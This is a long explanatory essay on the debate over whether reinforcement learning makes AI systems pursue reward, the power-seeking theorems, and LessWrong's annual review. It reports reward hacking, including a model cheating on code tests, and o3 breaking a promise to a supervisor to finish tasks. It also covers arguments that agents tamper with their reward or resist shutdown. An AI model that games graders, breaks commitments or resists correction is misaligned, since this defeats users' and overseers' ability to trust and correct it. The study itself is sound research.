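The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with some of the post but doubted the forecast. He argued that once a system understands the world well, the rule "do what I expect to earn reward" will tend to score higher than "try to complete the task", so training should come to favour it. Suppose an automatic test wrongly fails the correct program in one coding task out of 100. A system that tries to write correct programs will pass on 99 tasks, while one that tries to pass the test can do so on all 100. Turner's argument seemed to need rewards that match the task perfectly in practice, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition and which Turner hadn't mentioned in the post.

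Another commenter would have made only the softer claim that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. The commenter argued that if reward and finished tasks coincide in the first few examples, the system might come to pursue either or both, and it is hard to predict which.

Other critics agreed with Turner but thought his point was already known. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper that described deceptive alignment, already depended on his basic point, according to contributors to the paper who replied to him. One of them thought most serious alignment researchers understood it by then. A reader also quoted a 2019 report by Eric Drexler with a section on why RL systems are not the same as reward-seeking agents. Turner had considered whether everyone already knew this, but he found it unlikely because researchers kept writing things that suggested otherwise. One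 commenter, who often had to explain the point to colleagues, thought they understood it but hadn't applied it to the rest of their reasoning. Richard Ngo had reached a similar view earlier and thought Turner had stated it far too strongly.

Some of the disagreement came from the title. An RL algorithm searches for a policy that gets a lot of reward, so reward is the algorithm's target. The policy it finds may have a different target, or none. As one reader pointed out, "RL agent" can mean either the algorithm or the policy, and the title implied that there was only one target.

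Turner changed the text in response to problems like these. He had originally written that a system that doesn't think about reward before receiving it will not become a reward optimiser, because training will have no such thoughts to strengthen. In November 2022, he replaced this with the weaker claim that already acting for the sake of reward seems to be the most direct route to becoming one. In September 2023, he added a note limiting the post to methods that adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. Further down, however, he still suggested that the post's key lessons apply to the general case.

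### The opposite conclusion in a journal

About a month after Turner's post, *AI Magazine* published an article with nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) considered an advanced agent that must learn its goal while planning in an unfamiliar environment. They argued that, given a few assumptions, the agent's data about its goal will be ambiguous.

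Suppose someone sends an agent a large reward whenever a room is tidy. The agent could conclude that its goal is to have a tidy room or to receive the reward. Both hypotheses fit everything it has seen, because the reward has always come with a tidy room. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that no observation can refute the second hypothesis, and that this gives the agent an incentive to interfere with how it gets its reward. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced RL agent.

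The two arguments are about different kinds of AI system. The agent in the journal article forms hypotheses about its goal and plans around them, whereas Turner was describing a network that has whatever habits training happened to strengthen. Turner accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by design, would kill everyone and then wirehead forever, but he doubted that real training leads to anything like AIXI. So the dispute is mostly about which of the two systems future AI will resemble, and publication in a journal did not settle that. Cohen later discussed whether reward is really the target in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

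Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in deep learning, spoke at an alignment workshop that Turner attended. By Turner's account, Bengio claimed that trained policies will maximise reward by default, and cited Cohen's paper on the next slide. Turner challenged him during questions and later sent him the post, but Bengio still disagreed. Afterwards, Bengio seemed to back down, in a way that Turner couldn't reconcile with the slides. A reader of Turner's account suspected that Bengio had been talking about the algorithm and Turner about the policy.

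### A review withdrawn and restored

In his review, Olli Järviniemi ranked the post among the best of its year. He had read *Risks from Learned Optimization* and could repeat its terms, but he wrote that he understood the problem only after reading Turner. He thought some people really did treat reward as a system's goal by definition, and he had been one of them.

Järviniemi later retracted the review. When someone asked why, he said he had felt insecure about not knowing the details of the RL algorithms people use, and had been conforming to people who disagreed with Turner on related topics. Nobody had shown him an error, and he decided that the retraction was probably a mistake and reversed it. But he clarified that he now thought various forms of reward-seeking were very likely, and gave as a real example Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on the tests for its code.

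The clarification improved the review, since readers could easily have taken the original to mean that reward-seeking was unlikely. But the retraction suggests a weakness in a system where reviewers sign their names and choose what to review. A journal editor would normally have looked for a reviewer who knew the algorithms, and anonymity would have reduced the pressure to agree with respected colleagues.

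### What reward hacking can show

By 2025, researchers had many examples of reward hacking. For instance, a model asked to write a program might instead write code that contains the answers the tests expect. People kept asking Turner whether these examples proved him wrong.

Turner replied in December 2025 that the term covers two different things. A model that copies the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to do well on the task as specified. A model that rewrites the scoring program to give itself the highest possible score is pursuing the reward signal itself. Turner thought nearly all the observed cases were of the first kind, while his post had been about the second. He cited an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, which Claude did in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

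This distinction was already in the 2022 definition of a reward optimiser, so Turner did not invent it to save his argument. However, a system can also seek reward without tampering, by choosing actions it expects to score well. Turner acknowledged that nobody had a reliable test for this. The low rate of tampering is therefore rather weak support for his forecast.

In 2022, Turner had reasoned that a system early in RL wouldn't know about reward, so training couldn't strengthen thoughts about it. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before RL begins. Turner withdrew the argument and wrote that he now considered reward optimisation more likely, though he still predicted that ordinary RL would not produce a reward optimiser spontaneously. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose reward over the finished task more than 70% of the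 time in varied settings, and also try to influence the reward signal.

Other work from 2025 made it more urgent to know whether models pursue reward. Baker and colleagues found that models trained by RL on coding tasks wrote in their reasoning that they intended to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that training a model to hack openly made it misbehave in situations unlike those in training. Neither result shows that the models pursued reward, because a model can learn a narrow trick, such as skipping every difficult test, without any reasoning about the grader.

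### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A grader is the automatic process that scores a model's answers. A model that aims for high scores behaves just like one that aims to help its users, as long as the grader rewards what the users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two aims by giving models false beliefs.

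The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. If the first copy uses the grader's preferred style 90% of the time, and the second uses that same style, now preferred by users, 30% of the time, the gap of 60 percentage points measures how strongly the model favors the grader's preferences over users'. The documents described these preferences but not how AI models behave, so the models couldn't simply imitate them.

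The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

They then examined four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents set those other parties against each other, the results changed much less over the run. This suggests that training had made the model more sensitive to the grader rather than to authority in general. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and uncertain on the other two.

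The most worrying results came from an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then either break the promise or fail the task. The fake documents said either that the grader rewards finishing tasks while leaders want honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty while leaders want tasks finished. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

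| Stage of the o3 run | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 9% is as informative as the 87%. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually gave up the task, even though the documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. A model whose main goal was finishing tasks would not do this. Some of the drop may have come from the documents' heavy emphasis on honesty, which made both versions more honest overall. But that can't easily explain why the gap between the rates under the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78.

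Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to hack. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to hack. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points for the original and 15 for the version trained to hack.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that reward will be a weak motive, though they don't meet Turner's conditions for proving him wrong. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases, well below the 70% he required. The method also can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to another end, such as avoiding changes to its goals. If approval is only a means, the model may be closer to Carlsmith's schemer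 than to Turner's reward optimiser.

The effect may not be general either. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) described an attempt to replicate the experiment for a course. The attempt used Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after RL, and the effect did not appear. One student project is limited evidence, but it suggests that the result for o3 may depend on the model or how its developers trained it.

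### Why varied training might matter

One possible explanation is that developers train some models on a much wider range of tasks than others. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, used a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely.

Suppose that every rewarded use of a habit doubles its strength, and that a model practises ten kinds of task once each. A trick that works on only one kind of task doubles once. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can help with all ten, so it doubles ten times and becomes 1,024 times as strong. Even if it began a hundredth as strong as each trick, it ends up about five times as strong. If the model had instead practised one kind of task ten times, the trick for that task would also have doubled ten times and kept its lead.

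Turner had noticed this possibility in 2022. He wrote that training on many tasks might strengthen thinking about reward through many of them, while each specialised habit would be strengthened only by its own task. He also pointed out that such training would favour doing the rewarded activities just as much, whatever the motive.

Researchers can describe this kind of selection with an equation from evolutionary biology. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), *s* measures how strongly an answer shows some trait, and *ω* is the factor by which one step of training changes that answer's probability. If T is the average level of the trait, then

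T(after) − T(before) = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. For example, suppose that a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its answers. One step of training makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and all others 0.95 times as likely. The share rises to 24%, and the covariance is 0.04. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher reward. It only has to accompany it, like the colour of Turner's red object.

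Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a similar framework and tests it on real RL training. Its authors also come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They note that discussion of why traits spread currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and they want measurements that can test them.

Even if varied training does favour reward-seeking, it could also favour other motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) places reward-seeking in a family of motives that would all do extremely well in training, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise.

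### How far the correction held

The forums can't take full credit for finding the flaw, since Drexler and *Risks from Learned Optimization* had made much the same point in 2019. Turner added a blunt statement that people noticed. It is hard to say how long the correction took, because the assumption came from textbooks and common usage rather than from one publication. But formal publication was no faster. *AI Magazine* printed an argument for the opposite conclusion weeks after Turner's post.

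The people Turner criticised responded unevenly. Bengio disputed the point and may later have softened his position. Turner revised the most. He corrected the mechanism, narrowed the scope and withdrew an argument that didn't fit language models. He made most of these changes publicly, in dated notes on the post or in later writing. But he kept the title, and a critic complained that readers still came away with a grossly inflated belief because they overlooked the limits Turner had conceded.

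Later research depends less on the old assumption. Højmark and colleagues cite Turner for the point that a model can earn high reward without representing reward, and their experiment tests whether a particular model does represent it. They expect reward-seeking to increase, but they argue for this from how training works and from measurements. The narrow claim that reward-seeking is not automatic has therefore held up, and the null result for Olmo is consistent with it. The stronger reading, that reward-seeking is unlikely, now looks wrong for at least some heavily trained models.

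Better reviewing in 2022 could have separated these two claims, and Christiano's comment nearly did. But reviewing could not have settled the forecast, because that took experiments on unfinished versions of o3, which only OpenAI and its partners could run.

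## The power-seeking theorems, which passed both forum and conference review

Before Alex Turner argued that trained systems need not pursue reward, he spent years working on theorems about agents that maximise it perfectly. He wanted to test an old idea in AI safety, that capable AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general pattern, known as instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different final goals pursue the same means, such as staying alive and gathering resources. Sceptics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, thought people were projecting human ambitions onto machines.

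Turner posted his first results on LessWrong in December 2019. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a much revised version by Turner, Smith and colleagues, appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Both forum readers and conference referees therefore examined the work. Rohin Shah, who had denied in 2018 that coherence implies goals, was a co-author.

### Two doors

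Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to outcome A, and the right door leads to a room where the agent can choose between outcomes B and C. Each outcome lasts forever, and the three outcomes carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one of six possible orders.

| Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
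| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |

The right door is best in four of the six cases. Swapping the rewards of A and B in any row where the left door is best produces a row where the right door is best. The two rows where the left door is best are therefore matched by two where the right door is best, and outcome C gives the right door two more.

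Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose the options available after one action include a copy of those available after another, as B is a copy of A. Then, for any list of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of the list favour the first action as favour the second. They compared this to a vote that the larger set can't lose.

They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measured it like this:

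POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience. If γ is 1/2, a reward one step away counts half as much as a reward now, and one two steps away counts a quarter as much. The formula averages over many possible reward functions. It subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't control that, and the fraction at the front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

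If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in A has a power of 1/2, the average reward of one outcome. In the room behind the right door, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With *n* lasting outcomes to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1).

How often each door is best also depends on how much the agent cares about future rewards. Suppose the agent also gets a reward for passing through the room. If it cares only about the next step, it compares A with the room, and each door is best half the time. As it cares more about the future, the right door is best more often, rising to two thirds of the time.

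The result matters for AI because being switched off leaves an agent with very few options. If shutdown is one lasting outcome and the agent can reach 99 others only by staying on, shutdown is best in 1 of every 100 arrangements of the rewards. Turner and colleagues applied this to the video game Pac-Man. A player who touches a ghost is stuck in a single "game over" state, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of others. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

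### What the theorems assume

The theorems are about optimal policies, which always take the best action for their reward. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can see exactly which state it is in. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that policies learned in complex environments are rarely optimal, but expected the main conclusions to generalise.

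The theorems also require that the agent's rewards depend on the state of the world and not on its whole history. Shah had found this assumption missing from the coherence argument. Suppose A contains a red button and a blue button that do nothing. If "A after pressing red" and "A after pressing blue" count as different outcomes, each door leads to two outcomes and the right door loses its advantage. A reader later argued on the forum that one can split outcomes this way in any environment by adding a log of past actions to the state. Turner agreed and said that instrumental convergence doesn't apply to environments described that way.

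The biggest assumption in using the theorems to predict what AI will do is that every arrangement counts equally toward "most". The strict counting argument for scheming treats goals the same way. If developers want A and give it the top reward nine times out of ten, an optimal agent will take the left door nine times out of ten. Turner and colleagues conceded in a footnote that some arrangements may be likelier than others. They also noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They thought it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, which may be true, but they didn't prove it.

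The theorems also didn't prove that an agent with more power, as they define it, leaves people with less. A reader commented under Turner's original post, now called *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, that the same theorems could support a reassuring conclusion. If keeping options open tends to be optimal, the reader argued, AI systems should tend to avoid irreversible changes. Turner answered that agents eventually use up their options because they have to settle on some outcome. The reader replied that in many environments an agent could still prefer a reversible route. The mathematics doesn't establish which description fits a real AI, and the reader suspected that people with different views would draw different conclusions from the theorems alone.

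### The correction of December 2019

The post was originally titled *Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions.) It also claimed, without qualification, that optimal policies tend to seek power. Later that month, Shah and another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, told Turner that his last theorem didn't show this.

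Turner explained the problem in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, using an example that Shah had suggested. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career. Trade school gives the student more power because it keeps all three careers open, since the student can still go to college afterward. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, the student should go straight to college two times out of three, because trade school would be too long a detour.

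The theorem had compared how much different options contribute to an agent's power. An option's contribution is the chance that it is best, multiplied by its average reward when it is best. If three options have random rewards between 0 and 1, each contributes 1/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. Calculating these contributions requires already knowing how likely each option is to be best, which is what the theorem was supposed to reveal. Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological". He knew of no mistake in the proofs, but he softened the language of the post and went back to look for a better theorem.

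### The rewrite for the annual review

A year later, Turner rewrote his post for LessWrong's review of posts from 2019. By 23 December 2020 he had spent several hundred hours extending the results and revising the paper. The new version gave conditions under which seeking power is more likely to be optimal, and an example where it isn't.

In that example, an agent can go straight to a dead end or follow a path through two more places to a final choice. The chance that any reward is below *x* is x², so rewards tend to be high. The agent is very impatient, with γ = 0.12. Turner wrote that the dead end would be the better choice about 91% of the time, a figure that is still in the post, but his own formula gives about 51%. The chance that the dead end's reward is higher than *y* is 1 − y², and the path is worth at least 2/3 on average, so the answer can't be more than 1 − 4/9, or about 56%.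 The example still works, because it only requires the dead end to be best more than half the time.

Turner also changed some terminology after Andrew Critch, a co-author of the paper, asked what was supposed to be converging in "instrumental convergence", since optimal policies don't approach anything. Turner switched to "robustly instrumental", but few people adopted the phrase and he later switched back. A more important improvement came in 2021, when Turner and his colleagues found a way to do without the assumption that each state's reward was an independent draw from the same distribution. The version of the theorems behind the rewritten post had mostly relied on this assumption.

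John Wentworth wrote the most substantial review. He called the post excellent and its definition of power basically correct, but he thought a Markov decision process was a bad model for the subject. The model treats the whole world as one object with no parts, which makes it hard to define a resource or say what it means for two agents to compete for one. He compared the real world to a strategy game in which players can build or destroy almost anything if they have the resources. In the long run, how much each player has of a few resources determines what that player can do, so players with very different plans will fight over those resources. Wentworth wanted a theory that explained which features of the world produce such bottlenecks.

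Turner told him he was right, and added that he always hoped for reviews like this of his academic papers but rarely got a reviewer who understood the work so well.

Another reviewer thought the post had made the idea rigorous enough to withstand closer scrutiny from outsiders. A reader called Ofer disagreed, because he understood instrumental convergence very well but still couldn't understand the paper after hours of trying. Turner replied that most readers had understood the important parts, and offered to send him a new draft. He also said that two NeurIPS referees had been extremely positive about the work, while a third had been very negative and had identified real shortcomings, which Turner had since fixed. He planned to show the work to LeCun and other sceptics only after it had passed peer review.

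In later discussions, Ofer also argued that the theorems often fail to apply when the agent can undo its actions or when chance affects what happens next, and that the paper hadn't explained these limits properly. Turner strongly disagreed with most of this and pointed to the cautions he had included. The published paper does warn that irregular randomness can make its symmetry conditions hard to satisfy. Ofer may have been wrong about how well the paper explained its limits, but his difficulty suggests that few readers could have checked whether the theorems covered a particular case.

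### Agents that aren't optimal

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, another co-author, dropped the assumption of optimality in a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which NeurIPS also accepted. The paper's central idea is retargetability, which means that changing some setting can redirect a system from one outcome to another.

One of its examples is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and produces A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number changes the result from A to B, and the rule produces B for five of the six numbers. By contrast, a rule that always produces A isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

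The rule doesn't need to be intelligent or even sensible. In the example with two doors, an agent that tries to get the *lowest* possible reward also goes right in four cases out of six. The sequel therefore covers many more kinds of system, including some models of trained networks. But its conclusion is still about most settings, with each counted once. Developers want AI to be retargetable so they can aim it at what they want, and the theorem can't show how often they will succeed.

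Turner (2022) went much further in the abstract of his doctoral thesis, writing that his theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most possible goals conflict with ours. This prediction follows from the theorems only if training gives an AI something like a typical goal from that whole range, and the AI pursues it well.

### Turner turns against the work

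Later that year, Turner published his argument that reward is not the optimisation target, and it undermined his own theorems. They assume that an agent tries to maximise its reward function. If trained networks don't work like that, we can't learn much about their goals by counting reward functions.

On 16 May 2023, Turner put a warning at the top of the 2019 post. He still found the post beautiful, but called it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He expected it to harm the intuitions of readers who hadn't absorbed his post on reward, and said he would put the same warning on related posts. He added that the sequel treats reward functions more realistically.

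In his 2024 memo on counting functions, he described both papers as irrelevant counting arguments. He estimated that he had spent thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems because of the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers.

Turner's verdict may be a little too harsh. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 suggest that some heavily trained models choose actions because they expect a grader to reward them, so a theory of reward maximisers could have some relevance. But these models are far from optimal, and their behaviour depends on the specific rewards they expect, which developers choose. The theorems instead average over all possible rewards.

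### The philosophers' objections

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow approached the question using decision theory. He posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on LessWrong to get feedback, and *Philosophical Studies* published the final article, *Instrumental divergence*, in April 2024. Gallow (2024) asked what follows if an agent has random desires and pursues them rationally.

He found that such an agent does have some built-in biases. It is biased towards choices that leave less to chance. For example, if it can have A, B, or a coin toss between the two, the coin toss is never strictly the best option, whatever the agent wants. It is also biased towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom had predicted. An agent that wants to write a novel has a reason to avoid losing that desire, since the novel would then probably never get written.

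These findings support part of Bostrom's claim, but they fall far short of his conclusion that catastrophe is the default result of superintelligence, because an agent can avoid unnecessary risks and keep its desires without trying to take anything from anyone. Like Turner's theorems, Gallow's result starts from desires picked at random, so it describes what rationality adds when we know nothing about how an agent came to want things.

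David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, considered both of Turner's papers and other researchers' theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), a working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. He argued that the leading theorems face five challenges, and questioned how much we can learn from them about whether AI will soon threaten humanity's existence.

In June 2026, Thorstad returned to the subject in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), arguing that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence and that none of the leading defences of that version establishes it. A weak version says only that power is useful for many goals. Money is also useful for many goals, yet people turn down better-paid jobs and very few rob banks. To predict that AI will disempower humanity, one has to show that an AI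 would want that much power even after accounting for the downsides and the chance of failure.

A year earlier, Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) had reached a more sympathetic conclusion. It built a more abstract model of power and found "at least an element of truth" in the claim that agents with many different goals will find power useful. But Tarsney thought the claim might not help much with predicting what those agents will do. In the example of the student choosing between college and trade school, we can agree that trade school keeps more careers open and still not know where the student will go until we learn which career they want.

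### What each kind of review caught

Nobody has reported a fatal error in the main proofs. The wrong percentage in the rewritten post is a slip in an example. The serious mistake in 2019 was to misinterpret a correct theorem, and forum readers found it within weeks. Shah was unusually well placed to find it because he had given Turner detailed feedback over the summer, but that feedback hadn't prevented the mistake, and he and Kosoy saw it only after the claim was public.

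Conference review also improved the paper. The negative referee found shortcomings that the two enthusiastic referees had missed or forgiven. Turner had to deal with them before the work appeared, whereas a forum author can ignore a harsh comment and leave the post up. But Turner never said what the shortcomings were, so it is unclear whether they concerned the mathematics, the writing or the claims about AI.

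Neither forum nor conference review prevented the larger mistake of treating optimal policies as a good guide to trained systems. Turner and colleagues stated this assumption openly and justified it partly on the grounds that reinforcement learning aims to bring policies closer to the optimum. Referees from that field would have found this natural. Forum readers had less excuse, because *Risks from Learned Optimization* had already given them a reason to doubt the assumption. Turner himself connected that paper to the assumption two and a half years after the original post.

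Turner responded better than any other author in these cases. He corrected the interpretation within weeks, rewrote the post after a year, and eventually told readers not to rely on it. His warning appears at the top of the LessWrong page. NeurIPS has no comparable way to tell readers that an author now thinks a correct paper is misleading, though Turner added disclaimers to the version he controls.

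It is less clear that other people stopped relying on the theorems. One commenter had often recommended the paper to researchers at DeepMind, because a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference for them than Omohundro's. Conference acceptance made the work more persuasive to outsiders, as Turner had hoped when he decided to wait for it before approaching LeCun. But the referees had only checked whether the paper was good enough to publish, and readers could easily take their approval as support for the prediction that real AI systems will resist shutdown. Eighteen months after Turner called his own post practically irrelevant, Thorstad still thought the theorems worth a detailed rebuttal.

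## The LessWrong annual review: rules, turnout and results

Each winter, LessWrong users review a whole year of posts, after the initial excitement has faded and flaws have had time to show. LessWrong describes this annual review as "kind of like our site's peer review process". Alex Turner rewrote his power-seeking post for it, and John Wentworth's main criticism of the post was one of the reviews.

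### From nomination to final vote

Raymond Arnold announced the first review in November 2019, for posts from 2018. He had heard many complaints about scientific peer review, including that reviewers get little thanks and that their work varies enormously in quality. He didn't know whether a crowd or a few good judges would do better. He was most confident that the review should cover older posts. He thought that new posts drew votes and comments for being controversial, and that a rigorous post might get few comments because it left less to criticise.

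The process now takes about two months. For posts from 2023, *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (Arnold, writing as Raemon, 2024) set aside two weeks for nominations, four weeks for discussion and two weeks for the final vote. Anyone who had opened an account before 2023 could vote. A post needed two positive votes to reach the discussion and at least one written review to reach the final vote. Anyone could write a review, including the post's author.

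Users nominated 579 of the 5,330 posts from 2022, according to Ben Pace's *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024). Of the nominated posts, 363 got the two votes they needed to advance, and 168 got a review.

The top 50 posts go on a "Best of LessWrong" page. The team also published the results of the first three reviews as printed books, and Arnold hoped authors would tidy up their old work if it was going to be printed. One user said he would normally ignore or downvote a bad post, but felt forced to write a rebuttal if several people nominated it for a book of the community's best writing. The first review also offered $2,000 in prizes for authors and up to $2,000 for reviewers.

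Arnold wants the review to produce a list of winners and to reward authors for writing things that last. But he cares most that people spend two months rereading old posts, arguing about them and working out how the ideas fit together, which he calls a side effect. He admits to wondering every November whether the review is worth the trouble.

An old weakness of the forums is that readers of a popular post may never see the best objection to it. A change in the 2023 rules addressed this by displaying reviews with at least 10 karma next to the winning posts, including on the home page. Arnold gave the example of a reviewer who finds an important flaw in a post that most people liked. Many journals do less for critics, but the reviewer still has to win over enough voters to reach 10 karma.

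### What a vote costs

Each voter has 500 points to spend. A vote of strength *n*, for or against a post, costs

n(n + 1)/2 points.

A vote of strength 1 therefore uses 1 point, a vote of 4 uses 10 and a vote of 9 uses 45. A voter with 500 points can cast 50 votes of strength 4, 11 of strength 9, or a single vote of 31. This is a form of quadratic voting, which lets people express a strong opinion but leaves them much less influence over other posts.

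In the first review, one voter cast a vote of −30 against "Realism about Rationality", a 2018 post by Richard Ngo. The vote used 465 points (30 × 31/2), enough for 46 votes of strength 4. A reader wondered if it was an accident, since voters could also just choose "No" and the software might have turned a lone "No" into a very large number. The team answered that the software would have stopped at about −6, so the voter must have meant it.

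Ngo had argued that we shouldn't expect to find a clean mathematical theory of rationality and intelligence, which called into question some alignment researchers' search for one. Ben Pace (2020) estimated in *2018 Review* that a change of 10 to 15 in a post's score was enough to move it about 10 places. By that estimate, the vote of −30 may have moved Ngo's post down 20 or more places out of 75. A hostile referee can do at least as much damage to a paper but has to give the editor reasons, whereas this anonymous voter gave none.

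The written reviews of Ngo's post were more useful. One reviewer had left a mildly critical comment when the post came out, and was surprised when it became the top comment, since it hadn't really engaged with the idea. In the review, they tried to engage with it more, and said people seemed to value the post because it captured a question on which many disagreements in AI safety depend. The reviewer didn't think their own views depended on that question and suspected that other people were wrong to think theirs did, so they considered the post a straw man.

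A second reviewer had already debated Ngo point by point and still held the same position. This time the reviewer argued from first principles, starting with why some fields are clean and others messy, with mathematics and fundamental physics as the cleanest examples. Neither review could settle whether a clean theory of rationality exists, but both gave Ngo's readers a more considered objection than the popular comment from 2018. The post finished outside the top 15.

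### Who takes part

Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first review. Of the 430 who qualified, 59 voted, or about 14%. Later reviews let users with less karma vote, which accounts for much of the growth in the number of voters.

| Posts from | Posts written | Posts in the results | Voters | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 1,500 | 75 | 59 | 39 |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 209 | 408 | 100 |
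| 2024 | 4,826 | 196 | 363 | 94 |

For 2023 and 2024, the third column shows the number of posts that had at least one review and ended with a positive score, which was about 3% of the posts from 2023 and 4% of those from 2024. It is therefore normal for a LessWrong post to have no review, and the reason may just be that fewer than two people nominated it.

The number of reviewers has also grown more slowly than the number of posts. There were about 26 reviewers for every 1,000 posts from 2018, and 16 for every 1,000 from 2023. In the first review, 39 people wrote 120 reviews. Posts from 2022 received 227 reviews, but the team awarded prizes of $50 to $200 for the best ones and paid two users to write theirs. The team asked people to vote on at least six posts from 2023, but only 161 of the 408 voters did, according to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (Raemon, 2025).

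Some authors review their own posts. Of the 82 reviews counted in January 2020, shortly before the end of the first annual review, 24 (29%) were by 18 authors writing about their own posts. That left 58 independent reviews for 75 posts. Journals don't let authors referee their own papers. A self-review on a forum shouldn't count as an outside check either, but it can be the easiest way to get an author to say publicly which claims they still believe.

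As with karma, the votes of established users carry more weight. For posts from 2023, the team multiplied each vote by the strength of the user's strong vote, which was 8 or 9 for most long-term users and as high as 14 for a few. A vote of 4 added 36 to a post's score if the user's strength was 9, but only 4 if it was 1.

The results depend on who votes. In the review of posts from 2020, a project for estimating people's risk of catching COVID-19 won overall, but a draft report on AI timelines came first among voters with at least 1,000 karma and among Alignment Forum members. In the first review, Alignment Forum users put the technical post *Are Minimal Circuits Daemon-Free?* in their overall top ten, but it didn't make the main top 15.

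### Mistakes and tactics

When Pace announced the results of the first vote, he described two mistakes the team had made. One involved the voting page, which was supposed to show posts in random order. For the first half of the voting period, it listed those with the fewest nominations first. Between 15% and 30% more people voted on the posts near the top than on the others.

The second mistake was that the formula above charged for each negative vote as if it were one unit weaker. A vote of −1 cost −1 × 0/2 = 0 points, and a vote of −4 cost 6 points instead of 10. The team fixed this by weakening the negative votes of the 18 people who had gone over budget because of it, and few posts moved by more than one place. It also threw out one ballot that used 10,000 points.

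Pace thought most of the noise in the ranking came from how few people voted on each post. The number was typically only 10 to 20, so two or three voters could move a post a long way. He considered the ranking accurate to within about ten places.

Commenters also found a weakness in the rule, which let voters save points by lowering all their votes equally. Suppose someone gives 10 to five of 50 posts and ignores the rest. This uses 5 × 55, or 275 points. Giving the five posts 9 each and the others −1 keeps the same gaps between posts but uses 5 × 45 + 45, or 270 points. With the error in the first vote, these lower votes would have used only 225. One voter admitted to lowering every vote by 2, partly for this reason. A commenter on *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* suggested that the same tactic explained why nearly every post had a few small negative votes. A vote of −1 may therefore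 mean that the voter disliked the post, or only that they were saving points.

### Does the vote only repeat karma?

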